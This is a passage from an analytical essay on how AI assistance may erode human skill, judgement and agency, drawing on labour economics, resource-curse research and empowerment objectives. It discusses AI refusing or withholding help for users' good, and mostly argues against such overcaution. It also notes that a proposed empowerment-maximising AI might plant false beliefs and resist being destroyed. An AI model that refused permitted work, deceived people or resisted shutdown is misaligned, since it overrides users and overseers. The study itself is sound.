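Skill matters less when people use AI for company. Sharma and colleagues found that some users consulted Claude before almost everything they did, even asking whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of the conversations that showed moderate or severe dependence came from people whose other support had collapsed, because friends and family were absent or estranged or because the user had rejected them. Most of the others still had some human support and used the AI to fill the gaps. Users who became attached to Claude most often treated it as a substitute therapist, and many treated it as a romantic partner.

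These conversations can't show whether AI made people isolated or isolated people turned to AI. Trials can separate the two, and *Who's in Charge?* mentions several. In trials published in 2025, Kirk and colleagues and Luettgau and colleagues each randomly assigned people to different kinds of sustained conversation with AI. Neither found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being, but a lack of benefit is not the same as harm. Well-being is also a poor measure of agency, since a person could be content even though she has stopped making her own decisions.

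A 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, which the same paper summarises, bears more directly on judgement. People who discussed real quarrels with a flattering AI became less willing to repair the relationship. With a more flattering assistant, the man who asked his genie to smooth things over with his brother might have stopped wanting to reconcile.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues read the most popular posts in an online forum for people with AI partners, and found that several posters had started with practical tasks and drifted into companionship without intending to. People who post in such a forum are not typical of chatbot users, but their accounts are among the few real examples of small requests leading to a large change in someone's life that the person never requested.

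### The study that would settle the matter

None of these studies followed people for years and measured skill, judgement and agency together. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews existing studies according to whether they randomised access to AI and whether they tested people without it. In the paper's own pilot studies, students scored much higher on assignments for which they could use AI than in supervised exams without it, but assignments and exams differ in so many other ways that the gap could not be attributed to AI.

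A better study would randomly assign adults to three groups for several years. One group would have an assistant that does whatever they ask, another would have an assistant that makes them do part of the work, and the third would have no assistant. Every six months, everyone would do the same tasks without AI.

To test skill, the researchers could ask each person to write a difficult letter or plan a household budget. To test judgement, they could record at the start what each person cares about, then later show her a plausible plan that contains a factual error or conflicts with those values, and see whether she objects. To test agency, they could ask her to plan a free week and count how many different things she considers, which would test Mitelut and colleagues' prediction that options narrow. They could also check how many of her own goals she achieved, and ask her friends whether they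 still come to her for help. At the end, everyone would go without AI for a few months, to find out whether people who had lost skill, judgement or agency regained it with practice.

The hardest part would be keeping the last group away from AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 per cent still did after a stricter warning. Such cheating makes any effect look smaller. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 390 people in each. If a quarter of the group meant to avoid AI used it as much as the others, the difference would shrink to 0.15 standard deviations, and researchers would need about 700 people in each group.

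If people with the obedient assistant lost skills but still caught the bad plans and thought of as many things to do with a free week, the comparison with the minister and her staff would look sound. If they were happier than everyone else but could think of only one or two things to do, Mitelut and colleagues would have the evidence from real people that their simulations lack. Testing never-skilling would also require children who had never learned to do these things alone, and few parents would agree to have the assistant their child grew up with chosen at random.

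## How people and states fare when labour is not needed

People who use AI assistants today still live in societies that need their work. For evidence of what happens when that need disappears, researchers can look at people who have lost their jobs, retired or come into money, and at governments that get most of their revenue from oil.

People who lose their jobs lose their pay, and they may also lose their standing among their neighbours, their weekly routine, and the knowledge that somebody relies on them. A wish-granting AI would more than make up for the pay, but it might not restore the rest. Evidence about people without work therefore helps only if it separates the effects of poverty from those of the other losses.

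### Marienthal

In 1930 the textile factory closed in Marienthal, an Austrian village where nearly everyone had depended on it. A team from Vienna led by Paul Lazarsfeld studied the village from November 1931 to May 1932. By then unemployment affected about three-quarters of the families, according to the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study*. Lazarsfeld wrote in 1932 that the team had to invent and test most of its methods itself.

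The unemployed villagers suddenly had time to read, argue about politics and run their clubs, but they did less of each. The psychologist Oeser reports that they read very few books or newspapers, that political and debating clubs disappeared, and that people were late even for meals. Of 100 men, 88 carried no watch. Children asked for very little at Christmas and often began with "If I could wish, I would like". In *Marienthal*, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel concluded that long unemployment makes people so apathetic that they stop using even the few opportunities they have left.

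This also bears on Jedlička's expectation that people will fight back when machines take their jobs. Marcus explains that Otto Bauer, the leader of Austria's Social Democrats, suggested studying the village to settle whether long unemployment made workers apathetic or revolutionary. The team found that the workers' interest in politics had fallen. Clavey (2019) shows that the study was part of a debate among Austrian Marxists about the future of the working class, so the researchers were not neutral, but their finding would have disappointed anyone hoping for a revolution.

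The villagers were also very poor, and poverty may explain much of their apathy. The team found that families who were still coping had about 34 schillings a month per adult, with each child counted as a fraction of an adult. Resigned families had about 30, and the most apathetic had about 19. Since morale fell with income, a decent income might have spared the villagers much of their misery.

Comparing the village's wives with their husbands could help separate the effects of poverty from those of uselessness. According to Kontrast.at, the women who had lost their jobs still had work to do because they had families to look after. A husband and wife were equally poor, but only the wife still had a full day of tasks that others depended on. If wives held up better than their husbands, money could not be the reason. The test would be rough, though, because looking after a family on almost nothing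 is itself a strain.

The apathy in Marienthal gives optimists reason to worry about people who lose both their work and their income. To show that losing work alone causes such apathy, researchers would need to find it in a village where everyone still received full pay.

### What people lose besides money

Jahoda later argued that a job gives people five things besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with others, status, regular activity and a share in a common purpose. The psychologist David Fryer replied that lack of money causes most of the harm of unemployment, because it leaves people unable to plan. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), Chan, Bales and two colleagues at Google DeepMind review the evidence on this dispute and on several groups who live without ordinary jobs. Their employer develops the technology that might put people out of work, but their conclusions are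 not especially comforting.

Creed and Macintyre tested both theories on unemployed Australians. Financial strain was the best predictor of how people felt, but status, structure and common purpose also mattered. Social contact and regular activity made no clear difference. The researchers questioned each person only once, so some people may have felt more financial strain because they were already unhappy.

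Partial income support does not seem to be enough to protect people who lose their jobs. In Denmark, which has a strong welfare state, workers who lost their jobs when a plant closed were 79 per cent more likely than others to die in the year of the closure. Their death rate was still 11 per cent higher 20 years later. Danish benefits replace only part of a wage, however, so it is unclear from these figures how workers would have fared if they had lost their jobs but no income.

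The effect of status is easier to isolate. A German study followed unemployed people as they reached retirement age and became pensioners. Their income and daily routine hardly changed, but their satisfaction with life rose significantly. A wider European study found a 23 per cent fall in depression when people passed the early retirement age. Chan and colleagues think this is probably because nobody expects a pensioner to have a job. Some of the improvement could also come from no longer having to apply for jobs and face rejection.

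The new pensioners felt better, although they were no more useful than the month before. Perhaps being useless hurts much less when nobody is expected to be useful, which would be good news for anyone who expects to live with a wish-granting AI. A British study similarly found that unemployment did less harm to people whose partners, or many of whose neighbours, were also out of work.

### Retirement

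Retirement is the most common way to live without a job, and most people adjust to it well. In large American surveys, more than 90 per cent of retired people say they are satisfied with their lives. A study that followed people through retirement found that the well-being of about 70 per cent hardly changed, while about 25 per cent felt worse at first and then recovered. The other 5 per cent or so became steadily happier, and many of them had left stressful jobs. The study included only people who lived for about eight years or more after retiring, so it may have missed some who did badly.

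How people fare in retirement depends heavily on whether they chose it. Between 20 and 30 per cent of retired people feel that they had to stop working, for example because of illness or a layoff, and they report worse health and well-being than those who chose to stop. The difference remains after researchers allow for health and income. If a wish-granting AI took over a surgeon's work while she still wanted to do it, she would be more like the people who had to stop, even if she became rich.

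Rohwedder and Willis compared countries with different pension rules and found that early retirement leads to a significant drop in mental abilities such as memory. Later research in the United States and Britain confirmed this. Retired people also lose a little of their sense of purpose on average, although those leaving exhausting jobs with little freedom often gain some. The decline in mental abilities supports the worry that people lose abilities they no longer have to use, and shows that this can happen while they are satisfied with their lives.

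Voluntary work seems to help, even at an hour or two a week, and more so when volunteers feel appreciated. But patients appreciate a retired man who drives them to hospital because they need a lift, and with a wish-granting AI they would not need one. Hobbies are more reassuring, since gardening and dancing are also associated with better health in old age and don't depend on anyone needing the result.

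Pensioners have spent decades being useful, and many regard their leisure as earned. A 20-year-old whose AI grants every wish would have no such past. Pessimists should worry less if people who have never needed a job, and have chosen not to have one, keep their abilities and ambitions into middle age. Optimists should worry more if such people are content at 25 but can no longer think of anything they want to do at 45.

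### Winning the lottery

Lottery winners are a better test of what money alone does, because chance decides who wins. In several American and Swedish studies, 85 to 89 per cent of winners kept working. The average prize was just under $400,000 in the Swedish study and $7.2 million in one of the American ones.

A lottery prize of $400,000 would not let most people retire, since it would bring in $12,000 a year if invested at 3 per cent. But in the American study with the largest prizes, people who kept working had won $5.2 million on average, which would bring in $156,000 a year at the same rate. They presumably wanted something from their jobs that they could not buy. Winners were more likely to keep working if work was central to how they saw themselves or if they already found their jobs rewarding. Many Swedish winners used the money to take a few weeks of unpaid leave or work shorter hours.

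The lottery studies show that many people want to work even when they don't need the money. An optimist can take this as evidence that people given great wealth do not sink into idleness. A pessimist can answer that the winners kept their jobs because those jobs still existed, and that an AI that could do everything would leave most people with the same desire for useful work and no way to satisfy it. I think the pessimist has the stronger argument, because that desire is the wish such an AI would be least able to grant.

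### Giving people cash

The largest recent American trial of regular cash payments involved poorer and younger people than most lottery studies. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes how two charities, working with the research group OpenResearch, gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 people chosen at random. Another 2,000 people received $50 a month for comparison. All were aged 21 to 40, and their households had earned about $29,900 a year on average, so the larger payment raised household income by about 40 per cent.

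People who received $1,000 worked one to two fewer hours a week than the comparison group, and the share who had a job or were looking for one was 3.9 percentage points lower. Excluding the payments, their own income was about $1,800 a year lower. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. These effects were moderate and grew over the three years.

The researchers also asked people to record one full weekday and one full weekend day each month in a phone app. People spent most of the time they gained on leisure. They did not spend noticeably more time looking after children, exercising or improving their skills. More of them were interested in starting a business, but they were no more likely to start one, and they did not find better jobs.

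Although the recipients started out fairly poor, the payments improved their well-being only in the first year. By the second, it had returned to the level of the comparison group. One possible reason is that the recipients got used to the money.

A man with two extra hours a week may watch another film, but that doesn't show what he would do with forty. The payments were also too small to live on, and everyone knew they would end after three years, so people had good reason to keep their jobs. To learn more about a world with a wish-granting AI, researchers would have to pay a whole town enough to live well for life. Optimists would have reason to reconsider if the townspeople gradually dropped their plans and friendships, and so would pessimists if the townspeople found new projects and kept relying on each other.

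### Governments that live on oil

To test whether states look after the people they need, political scientists can study countries where the government gets most of its money from oil and ask whether the "resource curse" is real.

The political scientist Michael Ross made the best-known case that oil harms democracy in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). He compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, after allowing for differences such as income and religion. On a democracy scale from 0 to 10, a country as dependent as Kuwait or Nigeria was in 1995 scored about 1.5 points lower because of its oil. Ross suggested several reasons. A government with oil can keep taxes low, so people have less cause to demand a say in how it spends the money, and it can afford generous favours and a large police force. Growth from oil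 also does less than other kinds of growth to move people into education and jobs that help them organise.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that comparing oil-rich countries with others can mislead. Saudi Arabia is less democratic than Denmark, but it might have been so even without oil. They instead followed 168 countries over time, some from as early as 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as its income from oil and minerals rose. The countries generally did not, and in some tests they became slightly more democratic.

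Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that Haber and Menaldo had mixed two periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments in many countries then took over the industry, and the harm to democracy appears in the data only after that. In *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011), Kevin Tsui instead studied oil discoveries, which depend partly on geological luck. He estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, about what Iraq started with, leaves a country almost 20 percentage points less democratic after 30 years than its earlier trend would suggest.

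The evidence seems to me to favour a moderate resource curse that depends on who collects the money. If so, it may matter a great deal whether AI profits go to the state, a few companies or the public. Venezuela provides some evidence both for and against the curse. It became a democracy in 1958, when it was a major oil exporter, and stayed democratic for about four decades, but its democracy then decayed under a president with oil money to spend.

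All this research is about democracy, but a government could deny people a vote and still look after them very well. The Gulf monarchies come close to doing so. Chan and colleagues report that in 2001 most of these states employed more than 60 per cent of their working citizens, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90 per cent. Many of these jobs offered good pay, security and light work. Public employees in Arab countries report being happier than private employees do, and many young Gulf citizens would rather wait for a government job than take another kind.

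Gulf governments had less money to share after the oil price crashed in 2014, so they cut subsidies on necessities. Many people objected, and the authorities often responded with repression and tighter limits on public life. Kuwait has had the strongest elected parliament in the Gulf, but in May 2024 the emir suspended it for up to four years. A Gulf citizen may live comfortably for decades and discover only in a bad year how little she can do about her government's decisions. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment.

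Norway is the usual counterexample. It was a stable democracy before it found oil in the North Sea, and it has remained one while saving much of the money for its citizens' future. But most of the state's revenue comes from sources other than oil, so the government still depends heavily on workers. Norway's experience shows that good institutions can survive a large income from oil, but not whether they would survive if the state needed nobody's labour.

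The Gulf also raises a problem for the theory that states serve those they need. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, about nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work. The state needs their labour far more than it needs its citizens' labour, yet it treats its citizens much better. A defender of the theory can answer that an employer can send any one builder home and hire another, so no builder has much bargaining power. That answer is reasonable, but it narrows the theory to the claim that being needed protects people only if they are hard to replace or can act together. Many workers today are easy to replace and cannot act together.

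An optimist about AI would have more reason to worry if established democracies became less responsive to their citizens as oil replaced workers as their source of revenue. A pessimist would have more reason for hope if an oil monarchy rich enough to ignore its citizens gave them real power, and they kept it through a few bad years.

### Whether AI has begun to replace workers

The strongest evidence that AI is already reducing the need for some workers comes from American payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They rank occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks AI could do or help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed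 two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as much as in the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

Older workers show no such gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The falls were largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was steady or growing where AI mainly helps people do the work.

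Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that the AI explanation in an earlier version of the paper was flawed. Results in the August 2026 version address some possible objections, since the gap persists when technology firms are excluded and has kept growing long after interest rates peaked.

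The evidence from other countries is mixed. In Germany, the number of people aged 20 to 24 working full-time in occupations highly exposed to AI fell by 14 per cent after the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000, according to ifo Institute figures cited in Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). Yet total employment rose by 1.8 per cent in the most exposed occupations and fell by 6.4 per cent in the least exposed. A shrinking population of young people or longer training might explain part of the fall among young workers. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but that firms using AI heavily had not clearly cut their total staff.

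Infobae also reports a study of all 27 European Union countries by Eurofound, an EU agency, which found no disproportionate effect of AI on young people. The study looked at where people use AI as well as where they could use it. In 2025, 30.3 per cent of young people who had recently started a job were in occupations with high AI use, up from 27.7 per cent in 2019. After 2022, hiring slowed about as much for people aged 30 to 49 as for those under 30.

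Canada's figures are the hardest to reconcile with the American ones. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that between the six months before November 2022 and the six months before August 2026, the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4 to 3.3 per cent in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 per cent in jobs that AI is more likely to take over. If AI were the main cause, the second group should have had the larger drop. One of the study's authors mentions tariffs and immigration as other influences, and suggests that firms hired too many programmers during the pandemic.

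In the second quarter of 2026, 5.6 per cent of recent American graduates were unemployed and 42 per cent had jobs that did not require a degree, according to newmoney's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη ωθεί τη Γενιά Ζ προς τα τεχνικά επαγγέλματα*. These figures alone do not show the cause. Hale (2026), in *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*, reports a finding that AI is not the main or only reason for graduate unemployment.

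American workers as a whole are receiving a smaller share of what the economy produces. Labour's share of non-farm business output was 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the figures began in 1947, according to a preliminary estimate in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It was 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). On a broader measure, pay and benefits fell to 49.6 per cent of all the income the country generated (Hindustan Times, *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*).

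Most of that decline happened before AI chatbots were available. Economists blame cheaper computing, foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies. In *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the recent productivity gains also predate AI. On average, workers have still gained in absolute terms. Over the year to the third quarter, hourly pay rose by 1.0 per cent after inflation, though output per hour rose faster, by 2.1 per cent.

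Labour's share of income can fall while employers still need workers just as much. A ferry company might pay its crew half of its revenue one year and a third ten years later, but a strike by the crew would still keep the ferries in port. The theory of gradual disempowerment depends on whether employers can operate without workers, which the labour share does not measure.

The theory would be more credible if the gap for young workers spread to experienced ones, appeared in most countries and was largest at firms that had adopted AI for reasons unrelated to their finances. It would be less credible if AI took over many more tasks while hiring of young people recovered and pay kept up with output. The clearest sign that labour was no longer needed would be a long strike that failed because AI did the strikers' work.

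## Whether an AI should ever hold back help

A wish-granting AI writes an essay for a student who asks for one. Its designers could have made it ask why she wants the essay, offer to teach her, or refuse. Any of these might protect her ability to write, but each would delay the essay or keep her from getting it.

Paternalism means overriding or refusing a person's request in order to benefit that person. Refusing to write the essay is clearly paternalistic, while asking one question hardly is. Designers may also want the AI to do more than a person asks, such as warning her about a danger she hasn't noticed.

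### What obedience leaves out

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses a series of short memoirs to imagine humans who exist to serve ants. In the first, the humans build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters. They do these tasks well but never study the world, so they have no theory of infectious disease. When the ants start dying in large numbers, the humans don't know what to do, or whether it is their job to do anything. They keep serving the survivors while colonies collapse.

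The ants could not ask for a cure because they did not know infections existed. Similarly, the haulier never asked where five years of requests would lead, and an AI that only carried them out would not have told her.

A defender of obedience can argue that a wish-granting AI would do better than these humans because it understands what people take for granted. An ant that asks for a bridge surely assumes that a living colony will be there to cross it. But this kind of unspoken condition only rules out harm done by the bridge, and doesn't require the builder to look for a disease that has nothing to do with bridges.

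Conitzer then gives the humans more freedom. In one memoir they may only inform the ants, so they point out food and predators but can't explain infection. In another they may act on what they know, provided the ants could recognise the action. They steer infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal, and the fungus spreads. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what the ants would want if they understood as much as humans do. After some controversy it decides that they would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so engineers build them a spaceship, though the ants never asked for one and can't object.

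Conitzer finds none of these arrangements fully satisfactory. The restricted helpers let the ants die, and the council ends up deciding what is good for the ants. He is writing about machines as far above people as people are above ants, and for less capable machines the comparison exaggerates the gap. A doctor can explain infection to a patient in a few minutes, and an AI could tell the haulier in one sentence that she no longer makes any important decisions. As long as people can understand a warning, the story is a good argument for giving them warnings they didn't request. It doesn't support withholding the essay, because the ants died from too little help.

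### The case against paternalism

Somebody has to decide which help is bad for people. If the AI decides, adults need a machine's permission to live as they like. Mitelut and colleagues' plan to have AI score human agency separately has the same problem. If the company decides, a few employees make rules for hundreds of millions of strangers. An AI's rule applies everywhere at once, whereas a teacher who makes her pupils do their own sums affects one class, and their parents can complain to her.

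The evidence that help harms people is also too weak to justify refusing often. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, the less experienced doctors found more polyps when they had AI. A rule that made them practise without it might have protected their skill, but they would have found fewer polyps in the patients they practised on. Even strong evidence about averages wouldn't determine whether to help a particular person. Someone who asks for an essay may be avoiding practice she needs, or she may be a nurse between shifts who already writes well.

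Suppose 1,000 people ask an AI for a letter, and 100 of them would be worse off in the long run for getting it. If the AI correctly spots 80 of these but wrongly suspects 90 of the other 900, it turns away 170 people, more than half of whom would not have been worse off. A wish-granting AI would make fewer mistakes because it understands people so well, but that understanding wouldn't give it authority over them, just as a woman's sister doesn't gain authority over her by knowing her well.

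An AI that refuses requests for the user's own good needs some idea of what that good is, and whoever supplies the idea gains power over everyone who relies on the AI. A government might have it refuse to help people organise a protest, and justify this by saying, accurately, that protests are stressful and sometimes dangerous. An AI that simply grants wishes at least serves only its user's idea of a good life. Giving an AI a duty to protect people, in order to preserve their agency, could therefore speed up the concentration of power.

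In *On Liberty*, Mill defended people's freedom to choose for themselves, partly because "the mental and moral, like the muscular powers, are improved only by being used". Someone who wants the AI to hold back can quote this in favour of making a student do her own writing, which might make her a better writer. But if the AI chooses which tasks she may hand over, she gets no practice at choosing, and she might become worse at judging what is worth her time.

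Together these are strong reasons against refusal. They are much weaker against the AI asking a question or making an offer, because the decision stays with the person. They also don't apply to a refusal she arranged herself. If the student tells her AI in September not to write essays for her, it grants her wish by declining in November. She may change her mind at midnight before a deadline, as Alice did about the fast food. One compromise would be a delay she chose in advance, so that cancelling the instruction took effect the next morning. That would hold her to her earlier decision overnight without giving anyone else power over her.

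Designers can't avoid influencing people, because an assistant has to do something when a request is ambiguous. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein argued that designers should choose defaults that are good for people while leaving them free to choose otherwise. An AI that followed this advice could ask the student whether she wanted an essay or help writing one, then do whatever she said.

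### A lamp that asks questions

*The Two Merchants*, by the computer scientist David Bau (2025), is a parable about an AI that helps people understand their wishes. Two merchants sell magic lamps at a crossroads. One lamp contains a genie that works out people's deepest desires from their behaviour and fulfils them before anyone speaks. The other lamp grants no wishes, but its light shows people where their choices lead, and it "asks questions you haven't thought to ask". The crowd wants the genie. An old woman goes to the other merchant because she has had many wishes granted, and the only thing she lacked was knowing which were worth making.

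Years later, the genie's customers live in beautiful palaces that feel empty. Those who snacked when nervous have endless sweets, and those who avoided their neighbours have solitude. The owners of the other lamp live more simply but with purpose. Bau concludes that people don't really know what they want, and that AI should help them think better instead of thinking for them.

The story illustrates this view but is not evidence for it. Claude wrote the story after Bau showed it his research and asked it to criticise current ideas about alignment. The genie is also worse than a wish-granting AI, because it treats habits as wishes. A man who avoids his neighbours out of shyness has not asked to be alone. The old woman's lamp can only show her things, just as the humans could only inform the ants, so it would be little use if she caught pneumonia.

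One assistant could do what both lamps do. For the woman whose AI planned ten years of holidays, it might have been enough for the AI to ask once each January whether she wanted to plan the next one herself. Questions can steer people too, since somebody chooses what to ask, but she can ignore a question much more easily than a refusal.

### What the developers' rules say

AI companies already publish rules on how their assistants should treat people who depend on them. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can simply supply it unless she has said that she wants to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about her having other people to turn to. When a legal activity is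 dangerous only to the person doing it, Claude should generally lean towards respecting her choice.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier edition of the company's rules for its models, describes a part that "balances user autonomy with precautions to avoid facilitating harm or abuse". That wording applies more clearly to a request for a weapon than to a request for an essay. In October 2025 the company added a rule that discourages its models from fostering isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

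Asking what a person would endorse on reflection sounds like a small-scale version of the work of Conitzer's council, with the important difference that she can tell Claude it has guessed wrong. Publishing the rules also partly answers the worry about who decides. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that people need something concrete to examine, question and improve. A user who disagrees with a rule can at least find out what it is, although she can't vote on it and may have to switch to another provider.

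### Empowerment as a training objective

Designers could try to avoid judging what is good for people by training an AI to keep their options open, whatever they turn out to want. Researchers call this objective empowerment. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined an agent's empowerment as the most information its actions can carry about the state of the world some time later. If A is the action and S is the later state, then:

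empowerment = the maximum of H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is an observer's uncertainty about the later state, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the action. Both are measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The maximum is over every way of choosing among the available actions.

Suppose a woman in a lift has four buttons, each of which reliably takes her to a different floor. If she presses them equally often, an observer's uncertainty about which floor she will reach, H(S), is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Knowing which button she pressed removes all of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If every button takes her to the ground floor, only one outcome is possible, and her empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. It is also 0 if the lift ignores the buttons and picks one of the four floors at random, because knowing the button leaves the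 observer's uncertainty at 2 bits, and 2 − 2 = 0.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. Much of any program is predictable, and typing the predictable parts gives the programmer little influence over the result. So the researchers trained the assistant to write those parts and stop where she has a real decision to make. A language model estimated how likely each continuation was, and the assistant learned to write the longest one whose probability stayed above a threshold. If the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the probability of the whole stretch is 0.95 after one word, 0.86 after two, 0.77 after three and 0.23 after four. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant would write three words and leave the fourth to her.

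The researchers tested the assistants on hard programming problems, with another language model standing in for the programmer. On average, the success rate was nearly three times as high with their assistants as with conventionally trained ones. Eighteen people then tried one of these assistants and an ordinary one for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which. Of these people, 78 per cent said they would rather use the one trained for empowerment. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the ordinary assistant, and its suggestions were about half as long. People also deleted less of what they had accepted from it.

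People preferred an assistant that did less, which is encouraging. But the assistant held back only guesses about what they might want, and never refused a request. Ellis and colleagues also didn't test whether it left people more skilful. It might make beginners less skilful, because they learn partly by writing routine code and fixing their mistakes.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) try to correct two faults in the standard measure of empowerment. An AI that maximises it would offer people as many options as possible, even if they couldn't cope with them, and would have no reason to check whether an order was a mistake. Their own measure squares the probability that a person can attain each of her possible goals, adds up the squares and takes the base-2 logarithm. Four goals that she is sure of attaining still give 2 bits, but a goal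 she attains half the time adds a quarter as much to the sum as a certain one.

For example, suppose a diner ends up with the dish she really wants 88 per cent of the time from a menu of two, 60 per cent from a menu of six and 28 per cent from a menu of twenty. The menus are worth as much as 2 × 0.88² = 1.5, 6 × 0.60² = 2.2 and 20 × 0.28² = 1.6 dishes she could be certain of getting, so the AI would offer her about six. If a person gives the wrong order one time in ten, and each step of delay makes reaching her goal worth 1 per cent less, the AI's best policy is also to ask for confirmation once before acting.

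Heitzig and Potham expect that such an AI would teach people useful skills, though they don't prove it. To make people less dependent, they suggest having the AI plan as if it might break down at any time. It would then have a reason to keep the student able to write, without anyone deciding whether writing was good for her. This seems the most promising answer to the objections to paternalism, but it is still a theory that nobody has tried on people.

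### How the measure can mislead

A wish-granting AI would score extremely well on the standard measure. A woman who can bring about any of 1,000 outcomes by asking scores log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. She would score the same even if 998 of them never occurred to her, because the measure counts every action she could take, not only those she would think of. It therefore covers only one part of agency, the power to bring about outcomes. It leaves out the capacity to form aims, and it also leaves out whether anybody needs her.

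Empowerment also doesn't distinguish between important and trivial outcomes. A prisoner who can choose between 1,000 wallpapers for her cell has about 10 bits of empowerment, but she would have only 1 bit if her only choice were whether to leave. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, derive a link between empowerment and success at reaching goals, but they have to assume that goals are spread evenly over the possible outcomes.

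Empowering one person can also disempower another. In Yang and colleagues' grid worlds, assistants that maximised the user's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27 to 56 per cent of worlds, depending on what the assistants could do. Assistants that inferred the user's goal and served it did so in 49 to 96 per cent. The gap was widest when the assistants could freeze the bystander for three steps. Goal-serving assistants then disempowered the bystander in 96 per cent of worlds, perhaps because they treated the bystander's movements as interference, compared with 27 per cent for assistants that maximised empowerment.

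The researchers also tested an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment, using 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment objective had harmed the bystander. It raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Heitzig and Potham's formula protects the weakest person more strictly. At one setting, if one person loses her last choice between two options, no gain to seven others in her position can make up for it. Somebody still has to pick the setting, so there is still a question of who decides, though it is less visible.

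Their AI would also control people in some ways. It might give people false beliefs about each other if that helped them attain more goals. It would probably let people pause it, but it would usually stop them from destroying it, even if they wanted to be rid of it, because they would permanently lose its help. Heitzig and Potham discuss these possibilities openly and call for independent researchers to look for faults in the whole approach.

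### Measuring and limiting AI's influence

An AI can't preserve people's social roles or their say in society just by holding back help, because these depend on what other people and institutions do. A baker whose bread nobody needs loses that role even if the AI holds back perfectly. Some remedies therefore have to come from outside the AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the problem, limiting AI's influence and strengthening human influence.

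One proposal would track AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes and how much it spends without supervision. It would also measure how much popular culture people still create, and how complicated laws have become, as a rough guide to whether citizens can understand them. These figures would show whether people were losing social roles and collective agency, but not whether they found their lives meaningful. Competition could also make the figures unreliable. If a high share of AI decisions brought extra regulation, a haulage firm could pay a clerk to click "approve" on every contract, and those decisions would be counted as human.

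To limit AI's influence, governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict the assets that AI can own, and tax AI revenue to subsidise human work in important sectors. These measures would protect collective agency, and the subsidies would preserve some social roles. But subsidised work might not feel meaningful, because the workers would know that a machine could replace them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more value a limit sacrifices, the more people gain by evading it. A firm's owner will probably put up with a human approval rule that costs 1 per cent of profits, but if it costs 40 per cent, she will look for a way round it or move abroad. The cost is likely to rise as AI gets faster, so a rule that works today could fail in ten years even if nobody changes it.

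Their proposals for strengthening people's influence include faster and more representative democracy, AI whose output people can understand, and AI delegates that argue for each person's interests. They also suggest forecasting tools such as conditional prediction markets, in which people bet on what would happen if a government adopted a policy. With such tools, the villagers who lost their shop could have seen the loss coming and voted on it. These remedies protect agency, but they do little for social roles or the meaning people get from being useful. A delegate that stops to explain itself may also lose to one that doesn't, so people would be tempted to let theirs act alone unless they had a binding agreement with their rivals.

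### Taxing AI use

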